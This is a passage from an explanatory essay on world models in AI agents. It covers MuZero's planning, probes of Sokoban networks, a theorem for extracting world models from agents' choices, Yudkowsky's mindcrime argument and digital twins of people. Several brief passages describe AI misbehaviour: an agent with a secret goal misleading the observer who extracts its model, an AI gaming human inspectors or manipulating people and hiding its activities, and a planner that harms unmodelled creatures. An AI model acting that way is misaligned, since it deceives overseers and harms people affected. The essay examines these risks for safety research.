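In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues investigated how MuZero plays well despite these errors. They trained versions of it with a decoder, an extra network trained to turn each internal state back into a picture of the game. The decoder had little overall effect on how well the programs played. In Go and Gomoku (five-in-a-row), the pictures stayed fairly accurate for several moves but were blurry after twenty. In the Atari games, small moving objects blurred or disappeared much sooner. In Breakout, the decoder often failed to draw the ball even for the current frame, although the internal state may still have contained information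 about the ball that the decoder failed to extract.

In Gomoku, the search sometimes placed stones on occupied points or kept playing after someone had won. The pictures of these impossible positions were blurred, but the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten moves after the end of the game. The model had kept information about the result even though it no longer represented the board accurately.

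Averaging also helps, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. If a position's true value is 0.5 and the search estimates 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3 along one line of play, the average is exactly right. Guei and colleagues saw errors partly cancel this way in Go. In Pong, the errors mostly went in the same direction, so averaging did not reduce them, but they did not grow without limit. Very large searches made the programs worse at Breakout and Ms. Pacman, possibly because errors in long predictions built up faster than averaging could cancel them.

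### Planning without a separate world model

MuZero has a separate network for predicting the effects of its moves. Many other agents are trained with **model-free** methods, so they learn to choose good actions without being given an explicit world model. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found that a network trained this way can still learn to plan.

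Their network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. The researchers counted the network as planning if it formed possible sequences of future actions, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and used them to decide what to do.

Bush and colleagues first looked for plans in the network's internal activity. The network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers based on weighted sums, to predict from these numbers whether a box would later leave a square, and in which direction. Other probes predicted the player's movements. Both kinds did far better than probes given only the board, so the network's activity already encoded much of what it was going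 to do.

The predicted movements usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network seemed to build these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and to replace blocked routes. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions became more accurate, which suggests that the network used the extra time to improve its plan.

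But a probe can detect information that a network never uses. To test whether the plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They then used what the probes had learned to alter the network's internal activity so that it represented the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. When they altered the player's planned path, the network took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of trials, depending on the layer. Altering a box's planned path worked in 56 to 81 per cent of trials. Similar changes based on random probes worked in only 4 to 34 per cent.

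Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a similar Sokoban network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and found that they could read its plans directly, without probes. The network stores them in certain channels, each of which holds one number per square. A high number in a "right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will be pushed right. When the researchers erased these channels' memory of earlier steps, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other channels' memory reduced it by only 10.5 per cent. There were more plan channels than other channels, but erasing the memory of an equal number of plan channels still reduced the share by 41.3 per cent.

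The researchers also worked out part of the network's method. Connections between the channels extend a route one square at a time in the direction of the push, so they encode where a pushed box will end up. Walls produce negative numbers that stop a route and spread back along it, erasing its last few steps so that another route can replace it. The researchers had trained the network only on 10 × 10 boards, but they got it to solve a 40 × 40 level by strengthening the connections between channels by 40 per cent.

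The network therefore predicts the effects of its actions, even though nobody gave it a world model. But it builds part of each route backward from the target, so it does not simulate the game in the narrow sense of computing one board after another. Most of the evidence comes from Sokoban and from networks whose grid structure suits the puzzle. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a different type of network, but they leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. Richens and colleagues address the question without looking inside the agent, using a theorem about what its choices reveal about its world model.

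### When predicting detail helps

Guei and colleagues varied how much weight MuZero's training gave to redrawing the screen and found no consistent effect on its scores in Go or Breakout. An agent that can practise one game millions of times may gain little from predicting details that do not affect its reward.

Detail is more useful when examples are scarce or the agent has to do many different tasks. Zhu explains that a robot arm's action may consist of only seven numbers, while a camera image can contain millions, so predicting the next image gives the network much more to learn from in each example. The network can also learn from ordinary videos, which do not record actions as robot commands. But a model that has not seen the actions can only predict what usually happens next, not what would happen if the robot did something else, which limits its use for planning.

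A missing detail can also become important when the task changes. A model for fetching cups can leave out their colour until someone asks for the red one. In Grimm and colleagues' terms, the new request adds a function that the model must get right, which it can't do without including colour.

A compromise is to predict the internal state instead of the image. *Reinforcement Learning* describes EfficientZero, a version of MuZero whose training also penalises the difference between the internal state the model predicts and the one it computes from the next real observation. This cannot be the only goal of training because, as Zhu points out, a network could make perfect predictions by turning every observation into the same internal state, which would be useless for choosing actions.

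An agent trained to predict detail need not predict it while acting. Zhu describes Fast-WAM, a system that learns to predict video and actions together. It doesn't generate video when it acts, yet it performs about as well as systems that generate both. Zhu suggests that the main benefit of predicting video may come from what the network learns during training.

### Side effects that the reward ignores

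*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes such models' ability to leave out anything unrelated to the task as a strength. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, similarly says MuZero's model predicts the quantities that matter for planning. But what matters depends on the reward, which may leave out harms to others, as the route planner's goal left out schoolchildren.

Suppose a garden robot earns 1 point for each load of soil it delivers and loses 0.01 points for each second the delivery takes. Crossing the lawn takes 40 seconds and earns 0.6 points, but it crushes a hedgehog's nest. The path takes 50 seconds and earns 0.5 points. A model that leaves out hedgehogs still predicts both rewards exactly, so a robot that plans with it crosses the lawn.

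More training would not correct this, because the model already predicts reward without error. A longer search would not help either, because every simulated route leaves out the nest. If an engineer asked the robot to report any harm its plan would cause, it might honestly report none. Adding a penalty for crushed nests when the robot plans would not be enough, because the planner can penalize a side effect only if its model represents that effect.

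Value equivalence also suggests a partial solution. If the designers require the model to predict damage to nests as well as reward, a model that leaves out nests no longer meets the requirement. But the designers have to think of nests first, and the model may still leave out things they didn't think of, such as the frogs in the pond.

Harm that affects the reward only much later can also get too little weight. In MuZero's Atari training, the discount factor γ was 0.997, so a reward 1,000 steps away counted for only about 5 per cent of its full value. If crushing the nest led to a plague of slugs that slowed the robot the following summer, that slowdown would hardly affect its choice today.

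A model trained only on reward may still represent some side effects. For example, if the nest sometimes jammed the robot's wheels, representing it would help the model predict reward. A model that predicted camera images would probably represent a visible nest too, but it could miss weedkiller leaking into the soil.

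## Reading a world model from an agent's choices

Bush and Taufeeque and their colleagues found plans in their Sokoban networks by examining the networks' internal activity. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) used only an agent's choices. They proved that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, an observer can work out how its environment behaves by giving it different goals and watching the first action it takes for each.

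The theorem by Richens and colleagues challenges a view that the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in his 1991 paper *Intelligence without Representation*. Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an agent can behave intelligently by repeatedly sensing and acting, without learning an explicit representation of its surroundings. For example, a robot that checks for obstacles many times a second may not need a map of the furniture. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that model-free agents now handle many different tasks, which seems to support Brooks.

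### Goals, depth and failure rate

The theorem is about a simplified world with a finite number of states. The agent always sees which state the world is in, has at least two actions, and can eventually get from any state to any other. Each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, P. A world model here is a list of estimates of these probabilities.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. Its **depth**, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. If a cleaning robot must clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger, it can choose between two sequences of three sub-goals, so the goal has depth three.

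The **failure rate**, δ, limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible agent's chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60 per cent of the time. Engineers can build or train the agent in any way, but it must always make the same choice when it has the same goal and history.

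### Inferring the odds from a choice

Suppose a robot is standing near a door that sticks, and an observer wants to know P, the chance that a push will open it. The door closes again after each push. The observer gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can ring a bell and then open the door at most k times in ten pushes, or flash a light and then open the door more than k times in ten pushes. The robot's first action commits it to one of the two.

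If P is 0.3, the robot has a 38 per cent chance of opening the door at most twice and a 65 per cent chance of opening it at most three times. A perfect agent would therefore flash the light when k is 2 and ring the bell when k is 3. From this switch, the observer can conclude that P is between about 0.26 and 0.35. She only needs to see the robot's first action for each k, so she can stop it before it pushes the door.

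An imperfect robot may switch at slightly the wrong point. If δ is 0.5, it may choose an option with as little as half the better option's chance of success. When k is 1, it must still flash the light, because it has an 85 per cent chance of opening the door more than once and only a 15 per cent chance of opening it once or not at all. When k is 4, it must ring the bell, because that option is then more than twice as likely to succeed. It therefore first rings the bell when k is 2, 3 or 4. If the observer divides that k by 10 to estimate P, she is wrong by at most 0.1.

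More pushes give a more accurate estimate. Richens and colleagues proved that the error is never more than

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Each push adds two sub-goals, one for pushing the door and one for the result, and the bell or light adds another, so a test with 50 pushes has depth 101. If P is 0.5, the formula gives these limits:

| Depth n | Pushes | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
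|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 50 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 5,001 | 2,500 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 5,001 | 2,500 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

In the last row, the agent may succeed only a hundredth as often as the best possible agent, but we can still estimate P from its choices to within 0.1 because the goals are so long. The formula overstates the error for a perfect agent. Such an agent switches within one push of the average number of openings, so with 2,500 pushes the estimate would be wrong by at most 0.0004.

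The observer can repeat the test for every combination of state, action and next state. Once she has the full list of probabilities, she can in principle plan for any goal in that world, including goals that nobody has given the agent.

Planning uses a model and a goal to choose actions. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a model and an agent's actions to infer its goal. Richens and colleagues use the goal and the actions to infer the model, so their method requires knowing the agent's goal.

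### A test with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. In this version, the agent chooses between aiming for a run of successes and aiming for a run of failures. If P is 0.3, a robot at the sticky door should prefer to aim for three failures in a row (34 per cent) over one success (30 per cent), but it should prefer one success over four failures in a row (24 per cent). These two choices show that P is between 0.28 and 0.32.

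The researchers trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents at each level. With goals up to depth 10, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for the least experienced agents and 0.066 for the most experienced. At depth 100, the errors were 0.156 and 0.032. Raising the depth to 600 hardly reduced them further.

Most of the remaining error probably came from what the agents had learned. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times on average. If an outcome has a true probability of 0.2, an estimate based on 100 tries is typically wrong by about 0.03, and no method of questioning the agent can remove that error.

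Every agent failed completely at some of its goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The method still worked because the agents did well on average. As agents became able to handle deeper goals, the average error fell in proportion to 1/√n, the same rate as in the theorem.

However, all of these agents planned with an explicit world model. The extraction method used only their choices, so the experiment is good evidence that the method can recover a model that an agent has. The experiment does not test whether the method would work on an agent trained without one.

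### Immediate goals and single tasks

An observer learns much less from goals that the agent must achieve at the next step. Suppose the robot can push the door or knock on it, and wants it open one step later. If the robot pushes, the observer learns that pushing is at least as likely to work as knocking, but not whether it works 1 per cent of the time or 99 per cent. Richens and colleagues proved in a second theorem that even a perfect agent's choices when pursuing such goals put no limits on any individual probability. This is because if all actions had the same effects, any choice would be perfect, whatever the probabilities were. An agent with only immediate goals therefore does not need a world model of this kind.

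An agent with one long-term task reveals more about its world, but still only a small part of it. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates how much an observer who starts with no knowledge of the world would learn from the best policy for a single reward. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, policies that assign an action to each state. For a very broad class of rewards, each policy is equally likely to be the best, so learning which one is best gives the observer 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits of information. A full model of this world would contain 2,000 probabilities, which 46 bits could describe only very roughly.

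MuZero can succeed with a partial model without contradicting the theorem because its model needs value equivalence only for the game it is playing, while the agents in the theorem must succeed at goals that test every transition. The driver in the first example can reach the airport without knowing the streets on the far side of the city, but a taxi driver who has to take passengers anywhere needs to know those streets too.

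### Random choices and hidden states

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random and to agents that cannot see the full state of the world.

If an agent chooses at random, the observer has to repeat each question and see which option it chooses more often. Its failure rate must also be below 0.5. An agent that tossed a coin between ringing the bell and flashing the light would always have at least half the better option's chance of success, but its choices would reveal nothing about the door. With m pushes, Cifuentes proved that the error is at most

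√(2P(1 − P)L / m) + 2L / (3m) + 1/m, where L = ln[2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ)]

For P = 0.5 and 50 pushes, this gives 0.11 when δ is 0 and 0.18 when δ is 0.4. The original theorem gives 0.07 and 0.09 for agents that do not choose at random.

The new bound also holds when the agent cannot see the full state of the world, even if every state looks the same to it. A robot in such a world could not tell when it had reached the door, but the goals have no time limit, so if it moves and acts at random, it will eventually push the door ten times. Each push is as likely to open the door as a push by a robot that can see. The robot needs to know P only when it chooses between the bell and the light.

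Cifuentes points out that the goals in the proof therefore require the agent only to know which result is more likely, not to move around intelligently. This weakens the connection between the theorem and what most people would call general ability. The agent can also achieve one of these goals without knowing that it has done so. If the goals were instead about what the agent observes, an agent in a world where every state looked the same could perform perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false, because random movement would no longer be good enough.

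Cifuentes also strengthened the theorem by showing that the simpler goals about runs of successes and failures are enough. For ten pushes, the original goal covers all 1,024 possible sequences of results, while each simpler goal offers a choice between two sequences. If the agent does not choose at random and δ is below 0.5, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log m)/m, which is faster than in Richens and colleagues' general formula.

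### What the choices leave out

The theorem proves that a policy contains information about the environment, but not that the agent uses this information to simulate anything. An agent could look up its actions in an enormous book that lists the best one for every goal and situation. It could pass every test this way, and the observer could recover the probabilities from its choices, even though the agent never made a prediction. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem does not show whether an agent plans with its world model, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

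The recovered model can also miss rare events. Suppose each push has a 1 per cent chance of setting off an alarm. The alarm then has a 61 per cent chance of never going off in 50 pushes, so in the original either-or test, a perfect agent always bets on the smaller number of alarms. It would make the same choices if the chance were one in a billion. To detect an event with a probability of one in a thousand, the observer would need a test with about 700 pushes, or a depth of about 1,400. Rare events can be disastrous, so an agent that is competent by the theorem's standard may know very little about some of the worst things it could cause.

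A good model of single steps also doesn't guarantee a good long forecast, because small errors compound, as they do in MuZero's model. Even exact probabilities don't predict which events will happen. If the door opens half the time, a perfect model gives any particular sequence of a hundred results a probability of less than one in 10³⁰.

The agent may not know what causes what, either. Suppose a room's state includes whether there is smoke and whether the alarm is ringing. An agent could know the probability of each combination after every action without knowing whether the smoke sets off the alarm or the alarm produces the smoke. It would need to know this to predict what would happen if someone disconnected the alarm. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent must learn a causal model if it can adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment. An agent needs less knowledge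 to pursue new goals in an unchanged environment.

The assumptions also exclude some of the situations where foresight matters most. The observer's test requires the robot to return to the door after every push, so the proof does not cover irreversible actions. The proof also assumes fixed probabilities, which excludes rivals who learn from what the agent does.

### Good regulators and robots without maps

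Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed in the title of a 1970 paper that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator keeps something in a desired condition, as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. Their "good regulator theorem" influenced control engineering and cognitive science, but it proves much less than the title claims. According to Richens and colleagues, it shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must always respond to a given state in the same way.

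Conant and Ashby counted this fixed response as a model. But a heater left permanently on low also responds to each state in a fixed way, and its response contains no information about the room. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes that critics have also found the definitions of "model" and "goodness" too loose. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the proof covers only good regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex".

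Virgo and colleagues proved that if an agent can keep itself or its environment within a chosen set of good states, an observer can describe it as having beliefs about the environment and updating them as new information arrives. These beliefs may be trivial. For example, an observer could describe a heater left on low as believing only that the room stays comfortable at that setting. Different observers might also attribute different beliefs to the same agent. Richens and colleagues' theorem shows how to recover the environment's actual probabilities to within a known error, but it requires the agent to succeed at many long goals instead of maintaining one condition.

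Much of Brooks's view is compatible with these results. Virgo and colleagues note that artificial life researchers have built many agents that perform their tasks without any apparent model. A robot that only has to avoid obstacles may need very little knowledge of its world. Brooks also argued against explicit representations, which the theorem doesn't require, since the model can be implicit in the agent's choices. Part of the disagreement is about words. As Zhu observes, people use "world model" broadly enough to include a policy that captures the world only implicitly.

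The test in the theorem also prevents agents from using Brooks's approach, because the robot has to choose between the bell and the light before it has touched the door. If it could push the door a hundred times first, it could usually make the better choice without knowing P in advance. The theorem is therefore a good reason to expect a world model in an agent that must succeed at many long goals on its first attempt, but a weaker reason if the agent has time to experiment.

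### Limits on capability and help with safety

Richens and colleagues infer that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. If the real world is too complex or changeable for an agent to model, they argue, nobody can guarantee that the agent will succeed at a wide range of long-term goals. The agent would have to keep learning as it acted, and could learn only as fast as it could interact with the world.

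This limit is less strict than it may seem, because the agent needs to know only the odds, which is much easier than knowing the outcome, and δ compares it only with the best possible agent in the same world. Nobody can predict the next number on a fair roulette wheel, but an agent that knows the odds can bet as well as anyone. The limit matters more when the odds are hard to learn, as they might be for the effects of a new technology. Even then, an agent could do well at some goals by choosing options it understands, as a professional pinball player does when she aims for a ramp.

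Some proposals for making AI safe require an accurate world model to check an agent's plans before it acts. If the agent understands its environment better than its designers do, they may be unable to build such a model, so Richens and colleagues suggest extracting one from the agent. The extracted model would become more accurate as the agent got better at long-term goals, which is also when they expect some safety problems to become more serious.

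The method would need to become far more efficient first. A world described by 40 yes-or-no facts has about a trillion states, and therefore about 10²⁴ probabilities for each action. Richens and colleagues call for algorithms that can handle larger problems. The observer also has to decide which facts to include. If her description of the garden robot's world leaves out hedgehogs' nests, they will be missing from the extracted model too.

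The method also assumes that the agent is trying to achieve the goal the observer has given it. An agent that secretly had another goal could ring the bell or flash the light to mislead her about the door. An honest agent could still be wrong about the world. Richens and colleagues show that the method can then recover the agent's own beliefs, if the agent acts on them consistently enough. These beliefs would help the observer understand why the agent chose a plan, but if she checked the plan against them, she would repeat the agent's mistakes. She could find some of these mistakes by comparing the recovered probabilities with independent measurements, at least for events that happen often enough to measure.

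## Predicting people: when a model might itself be a person

Predicting whether a door will open does the door no harm. Most plans also depend on what people will do, and predicting people may be different, because a sufficiently detailed model of a person might be conscious. Yudkowsky raised this worry in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008). His argument has four steps:

1. An AI that acts among people will look for models that predict them as accurately as possible.
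2. The most accurate model of a person may be a simulation that reproduces much of the person's thinking.
3. Such a simulation might be conscious. If someone asked whether it had experiences, it would answer yes for much the same reasons as the person.
4. Running or deleting it could then be a serious wrong, even if the AI harmed nobody in the outside world.

Yudkowsky supports the second step with the history of astronomy. Early astronomers predicted the planets' positions with combinations of circles that looked little like the real solar system. Later astronomers calculated, moment by moment, how simplified planets would move under gravity. These models were accurate enough for astronomers to discover Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus.

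An AI could simulate a very large number of people. In *Mindcrime*, a LessWrong article, Yudkowsky imagines an AI trying to predict a man called Fred, who may be unhappy. The AI might run thousands or millions of versions of Fred, some of them suffering, and delete those that fit the evidence badly. This would matter even if the simulated people were not Fred, or even human. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls moral harm inside a computation "mindcrime".

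### What the argument assumes

The third step assumes that a computer program can be conscious. Anyone who thinks consciousness requires a living body will reject this. Yudkowsky's argument needs only a reasonable chance that the assumption is true, because the possible harm is so large.

The fourth step assumes that a simulated person matters morally and that deleting one is wrong. One reader of the 2008 essay doubted that switching off a virtual world with people in it would be wrong. Another thought personhood was a matter of degree, and said he cared less about a dog than a human and less still about a fly. But the problem remains even if personhood comes in degrees. If a crude model mattered a thousandth as much as a person, and such harms add up, deleting a billion of them would be as bad as killing a million people.

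The second step is about accuracy. A critic could say that a good model would summarise most of a person's mind, perhaps using one number for the person's anger instead of simulating the brain cells behind it, and so would not be conscious. Yudkowsky replied that the number would still be part of a running computation, which might be conscious as a whole. That possibility is a reason for caution, but not evidence that such models are conscious.

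Another reader asked why the designers had to solve this problem instead of leaving it to the AI. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would have to work out what consciousness is without simulating anything conscious in the process.

### A test that may err in only one direction

Yudkowsky proposes a safeguard called a **nonperson predicate**, a test that an AI would apply to a model before running it. The test returns either "not a person" or "don't know", and the AI may run the model only if the result is "not a person".

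| What the model really is | "Not a person" | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Never allowed | Required |
| Not a person | Allowed | Allowed, but the AI loses a harmless model |

The test does not have to recognise people, so its designers would not need a complete theory of consciousness. They could also combine several tests and run any model that at least one test cleared, as long as no test ever cleared a person.

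A test that clears only an empty program as not being a person would be safe, but a useful test must also clear models that predict people well enough for the AI's work. Yudkowsky said in 2008 that he had no test that handled more than trivial cases. Clearing whole categories of program is also risky. Yudkowsky points out that even simulations of gravity cannot all be cleared in advance, because an enormous system of orbiting bodies could in principle form a computer that runs a person.

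Even a nearly perfect test for whether a model is a person can fail when the AI searches for the most accurate model. Suppose the AI considers 1,000 models, of which 100 are people. The test clears the 900 that are not people, but it also clears one person by mistake. If the AI chose a cleared model at random, it would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of running a person. But it chooses the most accurate cleared model, and if the people are the most accurate models, it will choose the person that the test missed.

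Yudkowsky objects that if designers forbid the obvious ways of modelling humans, the next best method is unusually likely to be a strange one that creates a person in a way they did not imagine. This objection is strongest against a list of forbidden designs. A test that approves only models its designers understand well would let fewer of these strange methods through, but it would also reject more of the useful ones.

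One reader suggested that an AI forbidden to run a model could still reason about the model's general properties without simulating it, although the test would have to check that reasoning too.

### Chaos in the brain

An AI would have less reason to run detailed simulations of people if they predicted people badly. AI Impacts argues that even a copy of a brain as exact as physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second, because errors in brain activity typically have a Lyapunov time of less than a second. After that, heuristics might predict a person better than a simulation would. People use heuristics like this when they imagine themselves in someone else's position.

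There is good evidence that brains can be chaotic, but the figure of one second is less certain. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews experiments at several scales and finds both chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour at nearly all of them. In one group of guinea pig brain cells, errors doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. For the whole human brain, the clearest measurements come from epileptic seizures, during which errors doubled every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Researchers disagree about whether recordings of normal brain activity show chaos or just noise.

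A forecast can also stay useful for longer than one doubling time. If a simulation's starting error were a millionth of the maximum possible error, it would reach that maximum after about 20 doublings, or 6 to 10 seconds at the rate measured during seizures.

Random events in the brain could reduce how far ahead a model can predict a person. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) simulated a small piece of rat cortex with 31,346 neurons. They ran it twice from the same state but with different random events, such as a signal failing to pass from one neuron to the next. Within 20 milliseconds, the difference in the neurons' voltages between the two runs had reached more than half of its eventual size. When they removed the randomness and made one neuron fire one extra time in one run, the runs still diverged, though more slowly.

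*Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* describes a simulation with 3.5 million neurons in which the effects of one extra spike reached every modelled area in less than 50 milliseconds. *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex* reports that adding spikes to one neuron in awake mice produced widespread responses in the surrounding network.

However, a change in the exact pattern of spikes doesn't necessarily change what a person does. *Between Perfectly Critical and Fully Irregular* describes a model in which an extra spike's effect dies out on average. If each spike triggers 0.9 further spikes, one extra spike leads to about nine more before the activity returns to normal. Nolte and colleagues also found that some neurons responded to a simulated touch on the rat's whiskers at almost the same moments in every run, despite the chaos.

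Recordings from people also show long stable periods. In *A week in the life of the human brain*, Wang, G'Sell and colleagues (2024) recorded 20 epilepsy patients for 3 to 12 days with electrodes inside their skulls. The patients' brain networks stayed in stable states for minutes to hours, with bursts of chaotic-looking change in between. The researchers could tell from the brain activity whether a patient was using a screen, socialising or handling an object at the time, which is easier than forecasting what the patient would do. The network's path during a burst gave little indication of which state would come next until the burst was about three-quarters over.

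These studies support AI Impacts' claim that nobody could predict a brain's exact activity for long, but they don't show that a person's choices are equally unpredictable. A person asked for her name will give the same answer whatever her individual neurons were doing a second earlier. AI Impacts accepts that some behaviour can be predicted long in advance, and leaves open how far the statistics of the rest can be predicted.

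Its comparison with the weather is also weaker than it looks. AI Impacts says that averages of past weather are more accurate than a detailed model beyond the Lyapunov time, but forecasts remain useful through several doublings of their errors, especially when they leave out fine detail. A simulated person might likewise be useful for longer than a second.

Chaos could give an AI a reason to simulate more people. Suppose it wants to know which of two messages would be more likely to persuade Fred. A single simulation of Fred would soon diverge from the real man, but if the simulations behaved like him on average, the AI could test each message on 100 of them. If 70 agreed after the first message and 40 after the second, it would send the first. The AI wouldn't need an exact forecast, but each of the 200 simulations might be a person.

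Neither kind of simulation is close yet. Scientists have known the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but by 2023 nobody had simulated a worm that behaved like the real animal, according to AI Impacts. *ZAPBench* (2025) reports that larval zebrafish are the only vertebrates in which researchers can record the activity of the whole brain cell by cell. But an AI might build a person-like model from behaviour alone, so Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on brain scans.

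### Predicting individuals from interviews and surveys

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a language model could answer questions as a particular person. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers gave the model each transcript and asked it to answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. In the original result, which *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) cites, the model matched people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as people matched their own answers two weeks later.

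Park and colleagues have since repeated the test with a 2026 model, Claude Opus 5.5, and compared it with simpler methods:

| Method of prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Language model with demographic details only | 60.4% |
| Language model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Decision trees with demographics and other survey answers | 72.6% |
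| Language model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The 85 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because in the newer results, giving everyone the most common answer would score 59.3/79.5, or 75 per cent, on the same scale. A better measure is how much of the gap between that method and people's own consistency the model closes. With the interview and survey answers, it closes (72.8 − 59.3)/(79.5 − 59.3), or about two-thirds.

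The decision trees are directly relevant to Yudkowsky's second step. They sort people by a series of simple splits, such as whether someone attends church every week, and hardly anyone would think the trees are conscious. They were almost as accurate as the best-informed language model, though they had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the same questions. An open-weight language model trained on other participants' answers in this way reached 75.2 per cent.

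The language model could sometimes find an answer in the interview or infer it using general knowledge. For example, a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it for about four in ten.

The interview and survey answers did not help the model predict choices about money. Participants played five games for real stakes, including one in which they divided money with another person. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.29 with those answers and 0.27 with demographics alone. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The model tended to predict choices that would earn more money than people's actual choices. For a planner, mispredicting these choices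 matters more than mispredicting survey answers, because plans depend on what people do.

Other work on "digital twins", programs that answer questions as one particular person, has given mixed results. Twin-2K-500, a 2025 dataset by Toubia and colleagues, contains four rounds of surveys of 2,058 Americans. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that twins built from it were about 72 per cent accurate, or 88 per cent as accurate as people's own repeated answers.

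But a twin can seem accurate without capturing what makes a person different from others. Suppose nearly everyone rates holidays highly and dental visits poorly. A program that gives everyone these ratings will match each person's pattern of answers well, but it can't tell who likes holidays more than others do. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) therefore measured how well twins ranked different people on the same question. The correlation was modest, about the same as that between height and intelligence, though detailed information about each person improved it.

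*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar problem with personality scores. Many models' predictions stayed close to the population average, and even the best model, GPT-4, predicted individuals well only for some traits. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) had more success with new people and new products, but only within one task about prices, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of questions.

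An AI can therefore partly predict people without simulating their brains. This weakens Yudkowsky's second step for ordinary planning, where partial accuracy is often enough. An AI that books hospital appointments may only need to know that a patient has a 20 per cent chance of missing one. But the results don't show what the most accurate possible model of a person would be like. An AI trying to predict someone's choices in a completely new situation might do better with a model that thought as the person does.

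### Doing without models of people

Designers could avoid the problem by building AI that does not model minds in detail. Kumar and Garrabrant argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that researchers should put more effort into such systems. Their first reason was that people could check the system's work more reliably, and avoiding mindcrime was another.

In one example, an AI designs a city's transport system and people inspect the design. Suppose half of its designs are good, and inspectors approve 90 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones. An approved design then has an 82 per cent chance of being good. If the AI can predict what will impress inspectors, and so gets 80 per cent of its bad designs approved, the chance falls to 53 per cent.

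Kumar and Garrabrant also expect programming errors to be more dangerous in a system that knows a great deal about people. An error that reversed a program's goal would make a puzzle-solving program solve puzzles badly, but it might make a program designed to satisfy people's wishes pursue what they most wanted to avoid. An AI with a good psychological model could also manipulate people or hide its activities more easily.

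Kumar and Garrabrant admit that AI systems without human models would be hard to build and use. A transport system is for people, so even the task of designing one contains information about them. Designers often leave something important out of a goal, and an AI that understands people might recognise the omission. They also note that training an AI on human text and video makes it more likely to learn models of people. Most language models learn from human text, so avoiding models of people would mean training a very different kind of system. Kumar and Garrabrant think designers should either make human models very good or leave them out altogether.

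A planner that has little information about people may be less safe, because it may predict less of the harm it does them. Suppose the transport AI has data only on how many passengers there are, how much they weigh and how fast they walk. It might plan to leave a broken-down train in a tunnel for an hour, because the delay is short and the train is safe. It would not predict that frightened passengers might climb out onto the tracks.

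The AI could avoid some of this harm without modelling anyone's thoughts. It can learn from medical data that smoke injures people, and from past breakdowns that, say, one passenger in two hundred leaves a stopped train within half an hour. A program that uses such coarse facts about a population is very unlikely to be a person. These facts are less helpful for a kind of train that nobody has ridden. The AI would then need a better model of how passengers think, or the designers would have to let volunteers try the train first.

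## Certifying a plan: safety without foreseeing everything

We can't try out a plan for a whole country on volunteers first, as we can with a new train. One suggestion is for an AI to simulate the results of each plan it is considering and show them to people, who would choose the future they preferred.

Navigation apps already do something similar when they offer a driver three routes with an estimated travel time for each. She knows how much ten minutes matter to her, and she loses little if an estimate is wrong.

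### Choosing among simulated futures

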